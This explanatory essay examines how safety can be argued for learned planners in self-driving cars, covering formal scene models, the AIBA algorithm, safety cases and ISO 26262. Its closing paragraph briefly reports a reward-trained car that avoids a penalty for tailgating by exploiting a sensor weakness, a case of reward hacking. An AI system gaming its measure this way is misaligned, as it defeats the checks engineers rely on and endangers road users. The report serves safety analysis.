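# Safety arguments for learned planners in self-driving cars, and the role of formal scene models

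## How a self-driving car decides, and what a safety argument is

Several times a second, a self-driving car's planner decides where the car will go next and how fast. Engineers used to write the planner's rules by hand, and many still do. A learned planner is instead trained on data, often recordings of human drivers, so there is no list of rules to read. This makes it harder to show that the car's decisions are safe enough for public roads.

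Some engineers hold that showing that a planner is safe requires a formal scene model, which describes the surrounding traffic in a language with fixed symbols and exact meaning. For example, it states which lane a car is in, how far away it is and how fast it is moving. They argue that if the planner works from that description, people can derive what the car will do and whether the result is safe. Others would train one system to turn camera images into a path, put safeguards around it, and base the safety argument on its performance in tests and in the fleet. Both approaches are subject to the same rules, including ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems.

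One traffic scene is enough to follow most of the dispute. It comes from *AIBA* (2019), a paper by Trăsnea, Pozna and Grigorescu on how a car might choose between manoeuvres. The self-driving car is in the middle lane of three, here on a motorway. Car 2 is some way ahead in the same lane. Car 1, close by on the left, signals that it will cut in ahead of the self-driving car. Car 3, close by on the right, is about to stop. *AIBA* numbers the lanes from the right and gives every car a lane, a distance, a speed and an intention, so Car 1 is in lane 3, at distance d1 and speed v1, with the intention of changing lane. The self-driving car can keep following its lane, change to either side, or stop.

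### From sensors to steering

Engineers commonly describe the software as a sequence of sensing, planning and acting. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into an account of what is around the car, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into three parts. Mission planning picks the route to the destination. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre, such as slowing to let Car 1 in. Motion planning then looks for a path that is collision-free, comfortable and physically possible for the car. The safety dispute is about manoeuvres and paths, and "planner" here means the part that chooses both.

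Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles*, describe how a self-driving car processes data, drawing on a project that drove an automated vehicle in city traffic. The software first extracts features such as lane markings or the outline of a vehicle from the raw sensor data and tracks them over time. It then combines the tracked objects with a map and the car's own state into a scene, a snapshot of the road, the static objects, the road users and the relations between them.

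The planner uses the scene to select a manoeuvre and set a target pose, which is a position, heading and speed to reach. In the motorway example, that might be a point in the middle lane, well behind where Car 1 will end up. The planner calculates several candidate trajectories (paths with times attached) to the pose and keeps the one with the lowest cost, a score for undesirable features such as harsh braking. Low-level controllers convert the next point on that trajectory into a steering angle, a brake pressure or an acceleration. If no collision-free trajectory exists, the planner has to go back and select a different manoeuvre.

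Ulbrich and colleagues point out that only a simulator can hold a complete and correct scene. On the road, the scene is partial, uncertain and sometimes wrong, because it comes from the viewpoint of one or a few observers.

A planner's inputs and outputs vary from system to system. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, specifies them unusually precisely. In every cycle, the planner receives the tracked road users with forecasts of their motion over the next six seconds, a prediction of the space that vehicles will occupy, and an overhead picture of the drivable area. It also receives the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and a command to go left, right or straight. It returns six waypoints half a second apart. The plan therefore covers three seconds, or about 90 metres at 108 km/h, and the next cycle replaces it.

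### Three designs

In the oldest of the three designs, people write the rule that connects input to output, and the programmed planner applies it to a scene model. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example called PDM-Closed. This planner searches the road map for a sequence of lane centrelines to follow. It then makes fifteen proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions: on the centreline, a metre to the left and a metre to the right. It forecasts the movement of other road users by assuming that each will keep its current velocity, simulates how the car would drive each proposal, and scores the results for obedience to traffic rules, progress and comfort. At low speed, an emergency brake overrides the planner's choice if the forecast contains a collision within two seconds for which the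 car would be at fault.

Anyone who knows these rules can work out a good deal about the motorway scene by hand. While Car 1 is indicating but still driving straight ahead, a constant-velocity forecast keeps it in the left lane. The same forecast predicts that Car 3 will continue at its current speed, although the car is about to stop. This may be a weakness of the planner, but an engineer can find it by reading the rules.

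A learned planner can fill the same role and work from the same kind of scene. Le Large and colleagues run one, FlowDrive, alongside PDM-Closed on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded drives that gives planners the true positions of other road users and a detailed map. FlowDrive is a neural network that uses flow matching, a method that starts from random noise and moves it in steps towards a trajectory like those in the training data. No programmer specified what the network should do about an indicator light. An engineer can still read the inputs (lane, distance, speed) and the output, but learned parameters determine how the network gets from one to the other.

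The end-to-end system goes further and learns the perception as well. In the definition of Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a system is end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to driving outputs for the final driving task. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists the ingredients of that mapping, which amount to

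τ = f(I, M, E)

where I stands for the sensor inputs, M for map information, E for the car's own state, and τ for the planned trajectory. Training adjusts all of f together. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains, the error measured at the output produces correction signals that run back through every stage to the raw sensor data. Some such systems output steering and acceleration directly and have no separate trajectory at all.

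Early end-to-end systems produced little intermediate output that a person could read. ALVINN, a forerunner that predates deep learning, mapped road images to steering commands, and NVIDIA's 2016 network learned to steer from camera images alone. Many current systems produce more. Guan and colleagues stress that influential designs keep structured intermediate stages, such as lists of objects or maps of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because training ties those stages to the driving task.

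UniAD, a research system that recurs in this literature, has modules that track vehicles, map the road and forecast motion, and people can display their outputs. But its learned planner uses the modules' internal features, which are arrays of learned numbers. An end-to-end system can therefore contain a readable list of cars without basing its decision on that list. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged, bypassed its final plan and ran sixteen hand-written planners on the objects and road areas that UniAD had detected. The same trained network was thus tested both as part of an end-to-end system and as the perception stage for a programmed planner.

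### Claims, argument and evidence

Whatever the car's design, the company that builds it has to persuade others that it is safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. Regulators in these industries moved from prescribing methods to setting goals because they reasoned that the people who build and run a complicated system are best placed to work out how to meet those goals.

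A safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. In a small part of one for the motorway car, the claim might be that the car keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones: the planner accepts only trajectories that respect a minimum gap, perception measures the gap accurately, and the brakes deliver the deceleration that the minimum gap assumes. Together these are enough because, if they all hold, the car can stop in time. The evidence supports the smaller claims, and could include stopping tests on a track for the brakes and, for perception, a comparison of measured distances with those from a more accurate reference instrument.

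The argument about a learned planner is only one part of the car's safety case. Habli and colleagues separate the argument about a trained model, which must justify the model's requirements and its training and test data, from the argument about the surrounding system, including backup components and monitoring. They also report objections to safety cases in general. A safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found, and critics point out the lack of robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation.

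### Two ways to support the same claim

How could the builder support "the car keeps a safe gap"? One way is analytical inference, which derives the claim by proof or calculation from a model and stated assumptions. Suppose the self-driving car and Car 2 both travel at speed v. Car 2 may brake at any moment, at a deceleration of at most a. The self-driving car responds after a time t, during which it holds its speed, and then brakes at b or harder. Each car needs its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration, to come to a halt, so the gap has to be at least

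g = vt + v²/2b − v²/2a

For example, if v is 30 metres per second (108 km/h), t is half a second, b is 6 metres per second squared and a is 8, the self-driving car covers 15 metres before it responds and 75 metres while braking. Car 2 stops in about 56 metres, so the self-driving car travels just under 34 metres farther. If b is smaller than a, the self-driving car in this worst case is never the slower of the two. The gap therefore shrinks until both have stopped, and it is enough to check that some gap remains at that point. If Car 2 brakes more gently, more room is left.

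A single calculation covers every way Car 2 might brake within the assumed limits. To complete the argument, the builder must also show that the planner never accepts a trajectory that leaves a gap of less than 34 metres, which means reasoning about the planner itself. If Car 1 cuts in 20 metres ahead, the gap is immediately too short through no action of the self-driving car, so an exact version of the claim must state what the self-driving car has to do next.

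For larger problems, computers do the derivation. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) models the logic that supervises an automated car as a set of interacting state machines, with more than 2 million combined states and 2 billion transitions. A proof about the model can cover all of these, which road testing could not.

Statistical evidence supports a claim from observed outcomes in driving, tests or simulation. For a claim about the gap, engineers would drive or simulate the car for many hours, log the distance to the vehicle ahead, and count how often it fell below the minimum. The result is a rate with a margin of uncertainty. Look reports simulation results of this kind for collisions. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car in the way, UniAD's own planner hit that car 31 times and the best hand-written planner hit it 13 times. If the scenarios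 were independent samples, 13 hits would put the underlying collision rate between roughly 10% and 26%. But the scenarios are variations on a limited set of recorded scenes, so they are not quite independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Collision rates also depend on how collisions are counted. Look scored a hand-written planner and UniAD's planner on the same recorded drives with two different collision tests. On the stricter test, which checks the exact outline of the car at every step, the hand-written planner collided less often, in 0.14% of cases against 0.53% for UniAD's. On the coarser test it collided more often, in 0.75% of cases against 0.28%, but most of its collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the test had put the car's outline in the wrong place. Le Large and colleagues count only collisions for which the car itself is at fault.

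The two kinds of support can reinforce each other within one safety case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study that combines proof with testing, describes formal verification as establishing that every situation in a model of the physics is safe, and testing as giving evidence that the model works as expected. In the motorway example, the calculation assumes a figure of 6 metres per second squared for the brakes, which only measurements on real brakes can justify. Neither the formula nor the count establishes whether a gap of this kind is the right thing to demand. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* reserve the word "validation" for evaluating whether a specification is correct in this sense, and use "verification" for checking that a system complies with the specification.

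### The operational design domain

The figure for the brakes also assumes a dry road. Builders therefore state an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they designed the system for. For the motorway car, it might be motorways with marked lanes, in dry weather, at up to 110 km/h. Kuznietsov and colleagues explain that at level 3 of the industry's scale of automation, the person behind the wheel may do other things as long as the car stays inside the domain, but must be ready to take over when it leaves.

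The claims in a safety case apply only within its domain. An analytical argument needs its assumptions to hold everywhere in the domain, and statistical evidence needs test drives that resemble the driving the domain allows. Widening the domain to include rain would mean checking both again. If the wet road cut the self-driving car's braking to 4 metres per second squared while Car 2 could still brake at 6, the minimum gap at the same speed would rise from 34 metres to 53, and a log of dry-weather drives would provide little evidence of how often the car keeps the larger gap.

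## The claim that safety can be inferred from a formal scene model

*AIBA*, the source of the motorway scene, gives a short version of the argument for formal scene models. Trăsnea and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses a manoeuvre from a formal description of the surrounding traffic. They write that its main advantage is that the functional safety of the system "can be analytically inferred", and they contrast this with a neural-network black box. Two of the three authors worked at Elektrobit Automotive, and the algorithm runs inside EB robinos, that company's software framework for automated driving.

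### How AIBA chooses a manoeuvre

The algorithm imitates a human driver, who notices objects, judges which of them matter, imagines what they might do and then acts. Trăsnea and colleagues write these steps as functions, each of which takes certain inputs and returns an output. The process starts by turning the perceived scene into a collection of objects:

obj_gen: Σ × K × M → Ω

Here Σ is the perceived scene, K the set of object classes, M the measurements (such as speeds and distances), and Ω the resulting objects. The designers fix the classes in advance (traffic participants, pedestrians and buildings), so the model cannot represent anything outside them. Each object has its own properties and a list of ways it could interact with the self-driving car.

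The algorithm then weights the links between the objects:

link_gen: Ω × T → Λ

T describes the trajectory the car is trying to follow, and Λ holds the importance of each link. A link joins either the self-driving car to another object or two other objects to each other. Trăsnea and colleagues picture this step as an expert system, a program that applies human experts' rules. The most important links are those to road users who have priority under the traffic rules.

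With the weights in place, the algorithm simulates threats:

thr_sim: Ω_S × H → Θ × B

Ω_S contains only the objects whose links reach a minimum importance. For each of these objects, the algorithm runs models of what the object might do within the time horizon H, which extends from the present to a time δ later. Each model returns a threat level from the set Θ and a manoeuvre from the set B that would remove the threat.

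The algorithm next looks for the greatest threat,

(i*, k*) = arg max Θ(i, k)

where i counts the objects and k counts the models for each object. It takes the manoeuvre that removes this threat and simulates it against the other threats, and it goes on trying manoeuvres until it finds a suitable one. A last function, dsc: Λ × B → Δ, turns the links' importance and the chosen manoeuvre into a description in words. For the motorway scene, this might be that the car is slowing down because a car on the left is moving into its lane.

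### The motorway scene in numbers

Trăsnea and colleagues give the links to Cars 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. They consider four manoeuvres for each car: following its lane, changing to the right, changing to the left, and stopping. Each manoeuvre has an impact time, which is the time until a collision, and a second number. The paper gives no unit for the impact time and no label for the second number. The second number is presumably a probability, because the four values for each car add up to 1 and the highest belongs to the manoeuvre that the car intends. Four of the twelve combinations of car and manoeuvre are enough to follow the choice.

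| What the other car does | Link weight | Probability | Impact time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 changes to the right, into the self-driving car's lane | 0.3 | 0.59 | 20 |
| Car 2 keeps following its lane | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25 |
| Car 2 stops | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Car 3 changes to the left, into the self-driving car's lane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 |

The algorithm compares the threats with a maximum accepted level and starts from the most probable one. On these figures, the most probable threat is running into Car 2 while both cars stay in their lane. Slowing down removes this threat and, in simulation, also deals with Car 1's lane change, so the algorithm chooses to slow down.

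This is a sensible decision, but the paper does not give enough detail to derive it. The equation selects the greatest threat, while the worked example selects the most probable one, and no formula combines probability, impact time and link weight into a threat level. The greatest threat is Car 2 keeping its lane if threats are ranked by probability, and Car 2 stopping if they are ranked by shortest impact time. Dividing probability by impact time puts Car 1's lane change first, at about 0.03, against 0.024 and 0.02 for the two Car 2 cases. The ranking makes no difference here because slowing down helps in all three cases, but it would matter in a scene where the threats called for different manoeuvres.

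### What the formulas leave open

The earlier calculation of the 34-metre gap derived a claim from stated assumptions. *AIBA* has no equivalent claim, assumptions or derivation. It states no safety requirement, such as a minimum gap or a limit on collisions, does not define functional safety, and contains no proof.

The functions do not supply one either, because their notation specifies only the types of their inputs and outputs. A version of thr_sim that always returned "no threat, keep following the lane" would fit the notation, but a car using it would drive into Car 2. To prove anything about safety, an engineer would need to know how the function calculates its values and show that no dangerous object ever falls below the minimum importance. If the minimum were 0.2, for example, the algorithm would leave Car 3 out of the simulation.

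Trăsnea and colleagues allow the threat models to be analytical functions, fuzzy engines (which reason with degrees of truth) or "even neural networks". They cite NVIDIA's 2016 steering network as their example of a neural network. Allowing neural networks undercuts the contrast they draw in their conclusion. If a neural network estimates the threat from Car 1, the part of the algorithm that determines whether to brake is the same kind of black box that the formal representation was meant to avoid.

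The paper also provides no statistical evidence of safety. It names two simulators, GridSim and Virtual Test Drive, and describes the motorway scene, but it does not report collision rates, the number of runs or a comparison with another planner. The most charitable reading of "can be analytically inferred" is therefore that designs of this kind make such an inference possible, but somebody else still has to carry it out.

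### The argument in five premises

On that reading, the claim concerns a whole family of designs, and it rests on more than the algorithm. It needs five premises:

1. **Standards and regulators accept such an inference as evidence.** An assessor who receives the derivation of the 34-metre gap has to be willing to count it in the car's favour.
2. **The scene model can express what matters.** If the language has no symbol for an indicator light, no rule can tell the planner to make room for Car 1 when it signals.
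3. **People can define safe driving over the model.** The definition has to cover awkward cases too, such as Car 1 cutting in too close.
4. **People can show that the planner complies with the definition.** They have to show it for every scene that the model allows within the operational design domain.
5. **The model matches the road.** A proof that starts with Car 1 at 40 metres is no help if Car 1 is really at 20.

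The argument fails if any one of these fails. For example, a valid proof about the planner does not fix a distance that perception got wrong, and even perfect perception does little to show that a planner is safe if nobody can analyse it.

Even if all five hold, they show only that a formal scene model is enough for a safety argument, not that a safety argument needs one. Showing that it does would also require ruling out the alternatives. Guan and colleagues offer partial support for this second claim. They find that formal verification of end-to-end driving is much less developed than benchmarking, and that published safety evidence consists mostly of benchmark results. But these findings describe the field in 2026, and leave open whether proofs about such systems are possible or whether good statistical evidence could be enough without them.

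A formal planner also leaves some of the hardest problems unsolved. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) separates the difficulties caused by learned models from those caused by driving in an open world. Developers cannot foresee every situation on public roads, whether they write the planner's rules by hand or train it. Replacing a learned planner with a readable one therefore makes it easier to show compliance, but does much less to ensure that the scene model can express what matters and matches actual road conditions.

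ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, defines an AI model as one that draws inferences without being completely defined by human knowledge. Nolte and colleagues read this definition as covering both neural networks and expert systems that reason over an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations. On that reading, the specification can apply even to an entirely symbolic planner.

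### Proof or traceability

The claim that safety "can be analytically inferred" has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that someone can prove the planner satisfies a stated safety requirement in every scene covered by the assumptions. The weak reading is that engineers can see which objects and rules led to a decision, check the rules before release, and look for the faulty rule after an incident. These checks help engineers find mistakes but do not prove that none remain, so the builder still needs tests to estimate how often the car will fail.

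*AIBA* comes closer to the weak reading, but its description function receives the importance of the links and the chosen manoeuvre, not the workings of the threat models. It could report that the car slowed down for Car 1 without revealing how a neural network computed the threat level. Bellone, Sell and Soe, in *Glass-Box Automated Driving* (2025), warn against confusing explanations in words with true interpretability, because a readable text can fail to reflect what the system did. They favour interpretable models, but concede that a driving system made entirely of them is probably impractical. They suggest readable rules for decisions such as changing lane and neural networks for detecting objects.

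Much of the confusion between the readings comes from treating "interpretable", "formal" and "verified" as the same thing. A planner is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. "Formal" means only that the language is exact, and "verified" means only that something has been shown to match a specification. Torc, a developer of self-driving software, comes close to merging them when it calls its rule-based models "inherently verifiable and interpretable since the rules are hand-coded". For example, anyone can read the rule "brake when the car ahead is less than 10 metres away", and its meaning is exact, but at 108 km/h it fails the 34-metre requirement. It is easy to verify in the sense that an engineer can quickly check it, but the check shows that it is unsafe.

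A system can also be formal without being interpretable. A trained neural network is formal in the sense that it is an exact mathematical function, but nobody can read a driving rule from its millions of numbers. Researchers can still try to prove things about it. *Testing Between the Test Cases: Proving End-to-End Steering in Conditions You Never Drove* (2026) belongs to a line of work that verifies properties of networks without making them readable. Such proofs are technically difficult, but they show that a system need not be interpretable to be verified.

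### Who defends the claim now

Most current advocates defend some version of the weak reading. Their case builds on research on adding explicit knowledge to learned systems. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) surveyed this work in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, written for a German government-funded project whose members included Bosch, Continental and Valeo. They argued that training data cover dangerous situations poorly and that people cannot easily verify black-box models. Grabowski and Wang, at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and a Fraunhofer institute, proposed putting traffic law into an ontology so that engineers could trace the resulting decisions.

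Companies now sell a similar idea. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* (2026) reports on a partnership between Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella, and Oxford Semantic Technologies. The two companies translate traffic law into machine-readable rules and use a reasoning program called RDFox to check a car's behaviour against them. Ignite's chief technology officer promises "deterministic evidence" for European type approval, the process by which authorities clear a type of vehicle for the road. In TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge*, Ian Horrocks, an Oxford computer scientist who co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, proposes a "supervisory reasoning layer" that would monitor a car's behaviour and trace decisions back to rules, while machine learning would still handle perception.

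These claims come from people with a product to sell, and some go further than the design supports. Larkin (2026) writes in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* that the software can supply evidence of why a vehicle made every decision. But in the design described in *A Complement to Machine Learning—Not a Replacement* (Larkin, 2026), neural networks propose the behaviour and the reasoning layer checks it. If the car moves left without warning and breaks no rule, the layer can explain why it allowed the manoeuvre, but the reason for proposing it still lies in the network's parameters. "Deterministic" means that the same facts and rules always produce the same verdict, so if perception reports the wrong facts, the verdict will be consistently wrong.

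European approval may not depend on such explanations either. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first type-approval framework for automated driving, and finds that the regulation's scenario tests evaluate the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components. Machine-readable traffic law could help score those tests, and could do so equally well for a car with an end-to-end planner.

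Academic work on traffic law is more careful about its conditions. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, report that researchers have encoded several traffic rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and verified rules such as keeping a safe distance. These proofs rule out particular bad outcomes under given assumptions, if the vehicle's model follows the rules. Writing the rules is laborious because, as *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, the legality of a left turn can depend at once on signals, road markings and right of way, and varies between jurisdictions. The paper proposes using a large language model to derive machine-checkable requirements from the legal text. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) calls for verifiable reasoning in scene understanding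 too, and combines a neural summary of the scene with a symbolic check of its consistency.

Among companies that operate driverless vehicles, Waymo comes closest to defending explicit scene models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned driver whose parts exchange both arrays of learned numbers and structured lists of objects, their attributes and road elements. Waymo says the structured lists let it validate correctness and safety while the car is driving. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that pure end-to-end systems risk failures that are hard to understand, and describes a separate layer that checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. That layer is also "AI-based", so the safety case has to cover it.

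Waymo also has a commercial interest in this position. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) notes that a long, expensive race would favor Waymo because of its head start, while a shortcut would help newer rivals. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents the company's account of its architecture as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

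The self-driving company Aurora gives explicit rules a narrower role. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, describes a system that encodes the hard rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants (conditions that must always hold) and learns everything else from expert drivers. Urmson argues that a purely logical approach is bound to fail because no simple set of statements can determine whether to take a small gap in the next lane. This is a serious objection to writing the whole planner as rules, but a weaker one to defining safety over a scene model, since a minimum-gap rule can exclude dangerous lane changes without determining which of the remaining ones is best.

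Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026), an account of the company's own research, describes an experiment with a robot planner that has legal reasoning built in. The planner uses a learned model to predict the result of each action, extracts the legally relevant facts from the prediction, applies a logic of duties, permissions and exceptions, and discards the actions it classifies as illegal. Compliance improved substantially in simulation, but the robot's perception did not always match reality, and an abstract legal judgment was hard to turn into an exact physical limit on what the robot could do.

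## What ISO 26262 requires of a learned planner

The argument for formal scene models assumes that regulators will accept a derivation as evidence and that standards will allow it. *AIBA* promises an inference about functional safety, which ISO 26262 defines for cars as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including their software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It adapts IEC 61508, an older standard for safety-related electronics in general.

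ISO 26262 sets out a sequence of work from defining a system to making its safety case. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a slide deck from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, describes the standard as a process framework that specifies what developers need to do but not necessarily how. The standard neither requires nor forbids a formal scene model, so any advantage of using one has to come from helping developers carry out these steps.

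### From the item to the safety goal

Work begins with the item, the system or combination of systems that provides a function of the whole vehicle. For the motorway car, that function is driving within its operational design domain, and the item includes the sensors, computers, planner and links to the brakes and steering. HORIBA MIRA notes that the standard developed around "commodity" systems such as braking or steering. The motorway item is much broader because it also makes decisions that a driver used to make.

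Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They ask how the item could malfunction and pair each malfunction with the driving situations in which it might cause harm. For example, the planner might accelerate while Car 2, the car ahead, brakes hard. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 34 metres apart. Car 2 brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the self-driving car accelerates at 1. They collide after about 2.7 seconds, at a relative speed of almost 90 km/h.

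The engineers rate this event on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A collision at this speed could kill people in either car, so the rating is S3.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability). Cars ahead brake on almost every motorway journey, so the rating is E4.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Nobody in the self-driving car is watching the road, and the driver of Car 2 can do little about a car coming from behind, so the rating is C3.

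Rapita Systems, which sells software-verification tools, publishes the table that converts these ratings into an ASIL. When all three ratings are at least 1, the ASIL depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough. The ratings for the planner's hazard are 3, 4 and 3, which add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability would be C2 and the hazard would be ASIL C.

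For each hazardous event with an ASIL, engineers must set a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Here the goal might be that the car must not accelerate into a vehicle ahead. This goal has the same ASIL as the hazardous event, ASIL D, and so do the requirements that engineers derive from it, although the standard allows them, under certain conditions, to split an ASIL between independent components.

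The safety goals must also be complete, meaning that an item that meets all of them is functionally safe (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020, *The Quantitative Risk Norm*). The builder must argue for completeness in writing, and whoever reviews that argument must have the highest degree of independence the standard defines, because all later work depends on it.

### From the safety goal to a gap

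"Must not accelerate into a vehicle ahead" is too vague to program or test. It leaves open how close is too close and what the car should do when it gets there. Engineers could refine it like this:

1. **Safety goal:** The car must not accelerate into a vehicle ahead.
2. **Requirement on the driving function:** If a vehicle ahead brakes, the car must slow down early enough to avoid hitting it.
3. **Requirement on the planner:** While the gap to the lead vehicle is less than g, the minimum gap from the earlier calculation, the planner must output only trajectories that slow the car.
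4. **Requirement on perception:** Perception must detect the lead vehicle and measure the gap to within a stated error.

The wording now refers to a specific object, the lead vehicle, and a specific quantity, the gap. The engineers must then show that the software meets these requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) quotes the rule for this from the 2011 edition of Part 6, which covers software. Developers must demonstrate through traceability that each software unit fulfils the safety requirements allocated to it, and that the source code complies with its design specification. A software unit is the smallest piece of software that engineers can specify and test separately.

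In a programmed planner that works from a scene model, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares the gap with g, link it to the third requirement, and both to a test. A learned planner that works from the same model has no such line. But the gap is one of its inputs, so the engineer can set it to 30 metres, check whether the trajectory slows the car, and repeat the check for thousands of other gaps and speeds.

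Testing an end-to-end system against the third requirement is harder. To present it with a 30-metre gap, the engineer has to supply camera images of cars 30 metres away, varying their colour, shape and lighting. If the system accelerates, the engineer cannot tell from the test whether it misjudged the distance or judged it correctly and accelerated anyway. The engineer therefore cannot assign the third and fourth requirements to separate components. A readable list of detected cars, like UniAD's, does not solve this problem if the planner ignores the list.

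These steps favour designs that represent the lead vehicle and the gap explicitly, but they do not rule out others. The builder of an end-to-end system can keep the requirement at the level of the whole car and measure the gap with a separate instrument on a test track, or read it from a simulator. The builder can also add a checker that makes its own estimate of the gap. However, an end-to-end design loses the ability to argue about perception and planning separately, which matters most at ASIL D.

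The advantage of a formal scene model is also limited, because the planner needs only a few numbers for this requirement: the gap between the two cars, their speeds and their braking limits. A full language of typed objects and relations becomes useful for requirements that depend on lanes, intentions and priority, such as giving way to Car 1 when it signals.

### When exposure depends on the planner

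The E4 rating treats the need to brake hard as a fact about motorways. This works for human drivers, because engineers can estimate exposure from statistics on how people drive. Warg and colleagues argue that it works badly when the item makes the driving decisions, because a planner that leaves long gaps will rarely need to brake hard. In their example, an instruction to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable would make braking well above 4 m/s² very rare. Exposure then depends partly on the design, so using it as an input to the analysis risks a circular argument.

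The list of malfunctions raises a similar difficulty. Warg and colleagues consider a fault that reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. With a human driver, this is a hazard because the driver expects the car to brake harder. An automated car that has detected the fault can adjust. In the motorway example, cutting the car's braking from 6 to 4 metres per second squared raises the minimum gap from 34 metres to 71, and a planner that keeps 71 metres is as safe in this respect as it was before the fault. Warg and colleagues also point out that the number of situations to consider is virtually infinite unless the operational design domain is very narrow, and that how often a situation such as snow occurs varies with place and season.

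They propose replacing the list of situations with a budget for accidents. The builder first sorts consequences into classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and sets a maximum frequency F for each. The builder then divides all conceivable incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, such as collisions with pedestrians above a certain speed. If f(j, k) is how often incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j, every class j must satisfy

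f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + … + f(j, n) < F(j)

Each incident type becomes a safety goal with a maximum frequency. Suppose the limit for severe injuries is 10 per billion hours of driving (all figures here are invented). If rear-end collisions cause 4, lane-change collisions 3 and everything else 2, the total of 9 is within the limit.

A goal of this kind does not mention a lead vehicle or a gap. It is closer to the kind of claim that statistical evidence supports, so it would remove some of the advantage that the conventional route gives to explicit scene models. Some advantage would remain, because Warg and colleagues want goals that engineers can refine and verify, and they expect the builder to return to analysing scenarios and failures when working out how to meet those goals. Their method is also a proposed adaptation of the standard, and they leave open who should decide what frequencies are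 acceptable.

### Training data in place of a specification

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) is the best-known study of how machine learning fits the standard. It covers the 2011 edition, so its findings are partly out of date, but later work still relies on its account of the main difficulty.

ISO 26262 follows the V-model, in which engineers refine requirements down to code and then test back up through the same levels. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, explain that this process assumes a complete specification of what each component should do. A learned component instead has a training set, which is necessarily incomplete. A planner's training data might show what human drivers did on straight roads when the car ahead braked at 28 metres and at 35, but the data do not specify what the planner should do at 31 metres on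 a bend. The trained planner will still produce an answer, but engineers have no specification for judging whether it is right.

A written requirement can fill part of this gap. For perception, Salay and colleagues doubt that one could ever fill all of it, because nobody can state exact rules for what counts as a pedestrian. They suggest partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would let a program discard taller detections. They also recommend that the standard require conventional programming where engineers can fully specify a function, and machine learning where they cannot.

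That recommendation separates the parts of a planner that are easy to specify, such as a minimum gap, from those that are not, such as Urmson's example of deciding whether to take a small gap in the next lane. Salay and colleagues mention a design that fits this division, in which a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours limits what the learned component can choose.

Even an explicit value for the gap can be misleading if the planner learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Salay and colleagues describe a car that is penalized for driving too close and avoids the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that it can't detect how close it is. A test that measured the gap with those same sensors would miss the problem.

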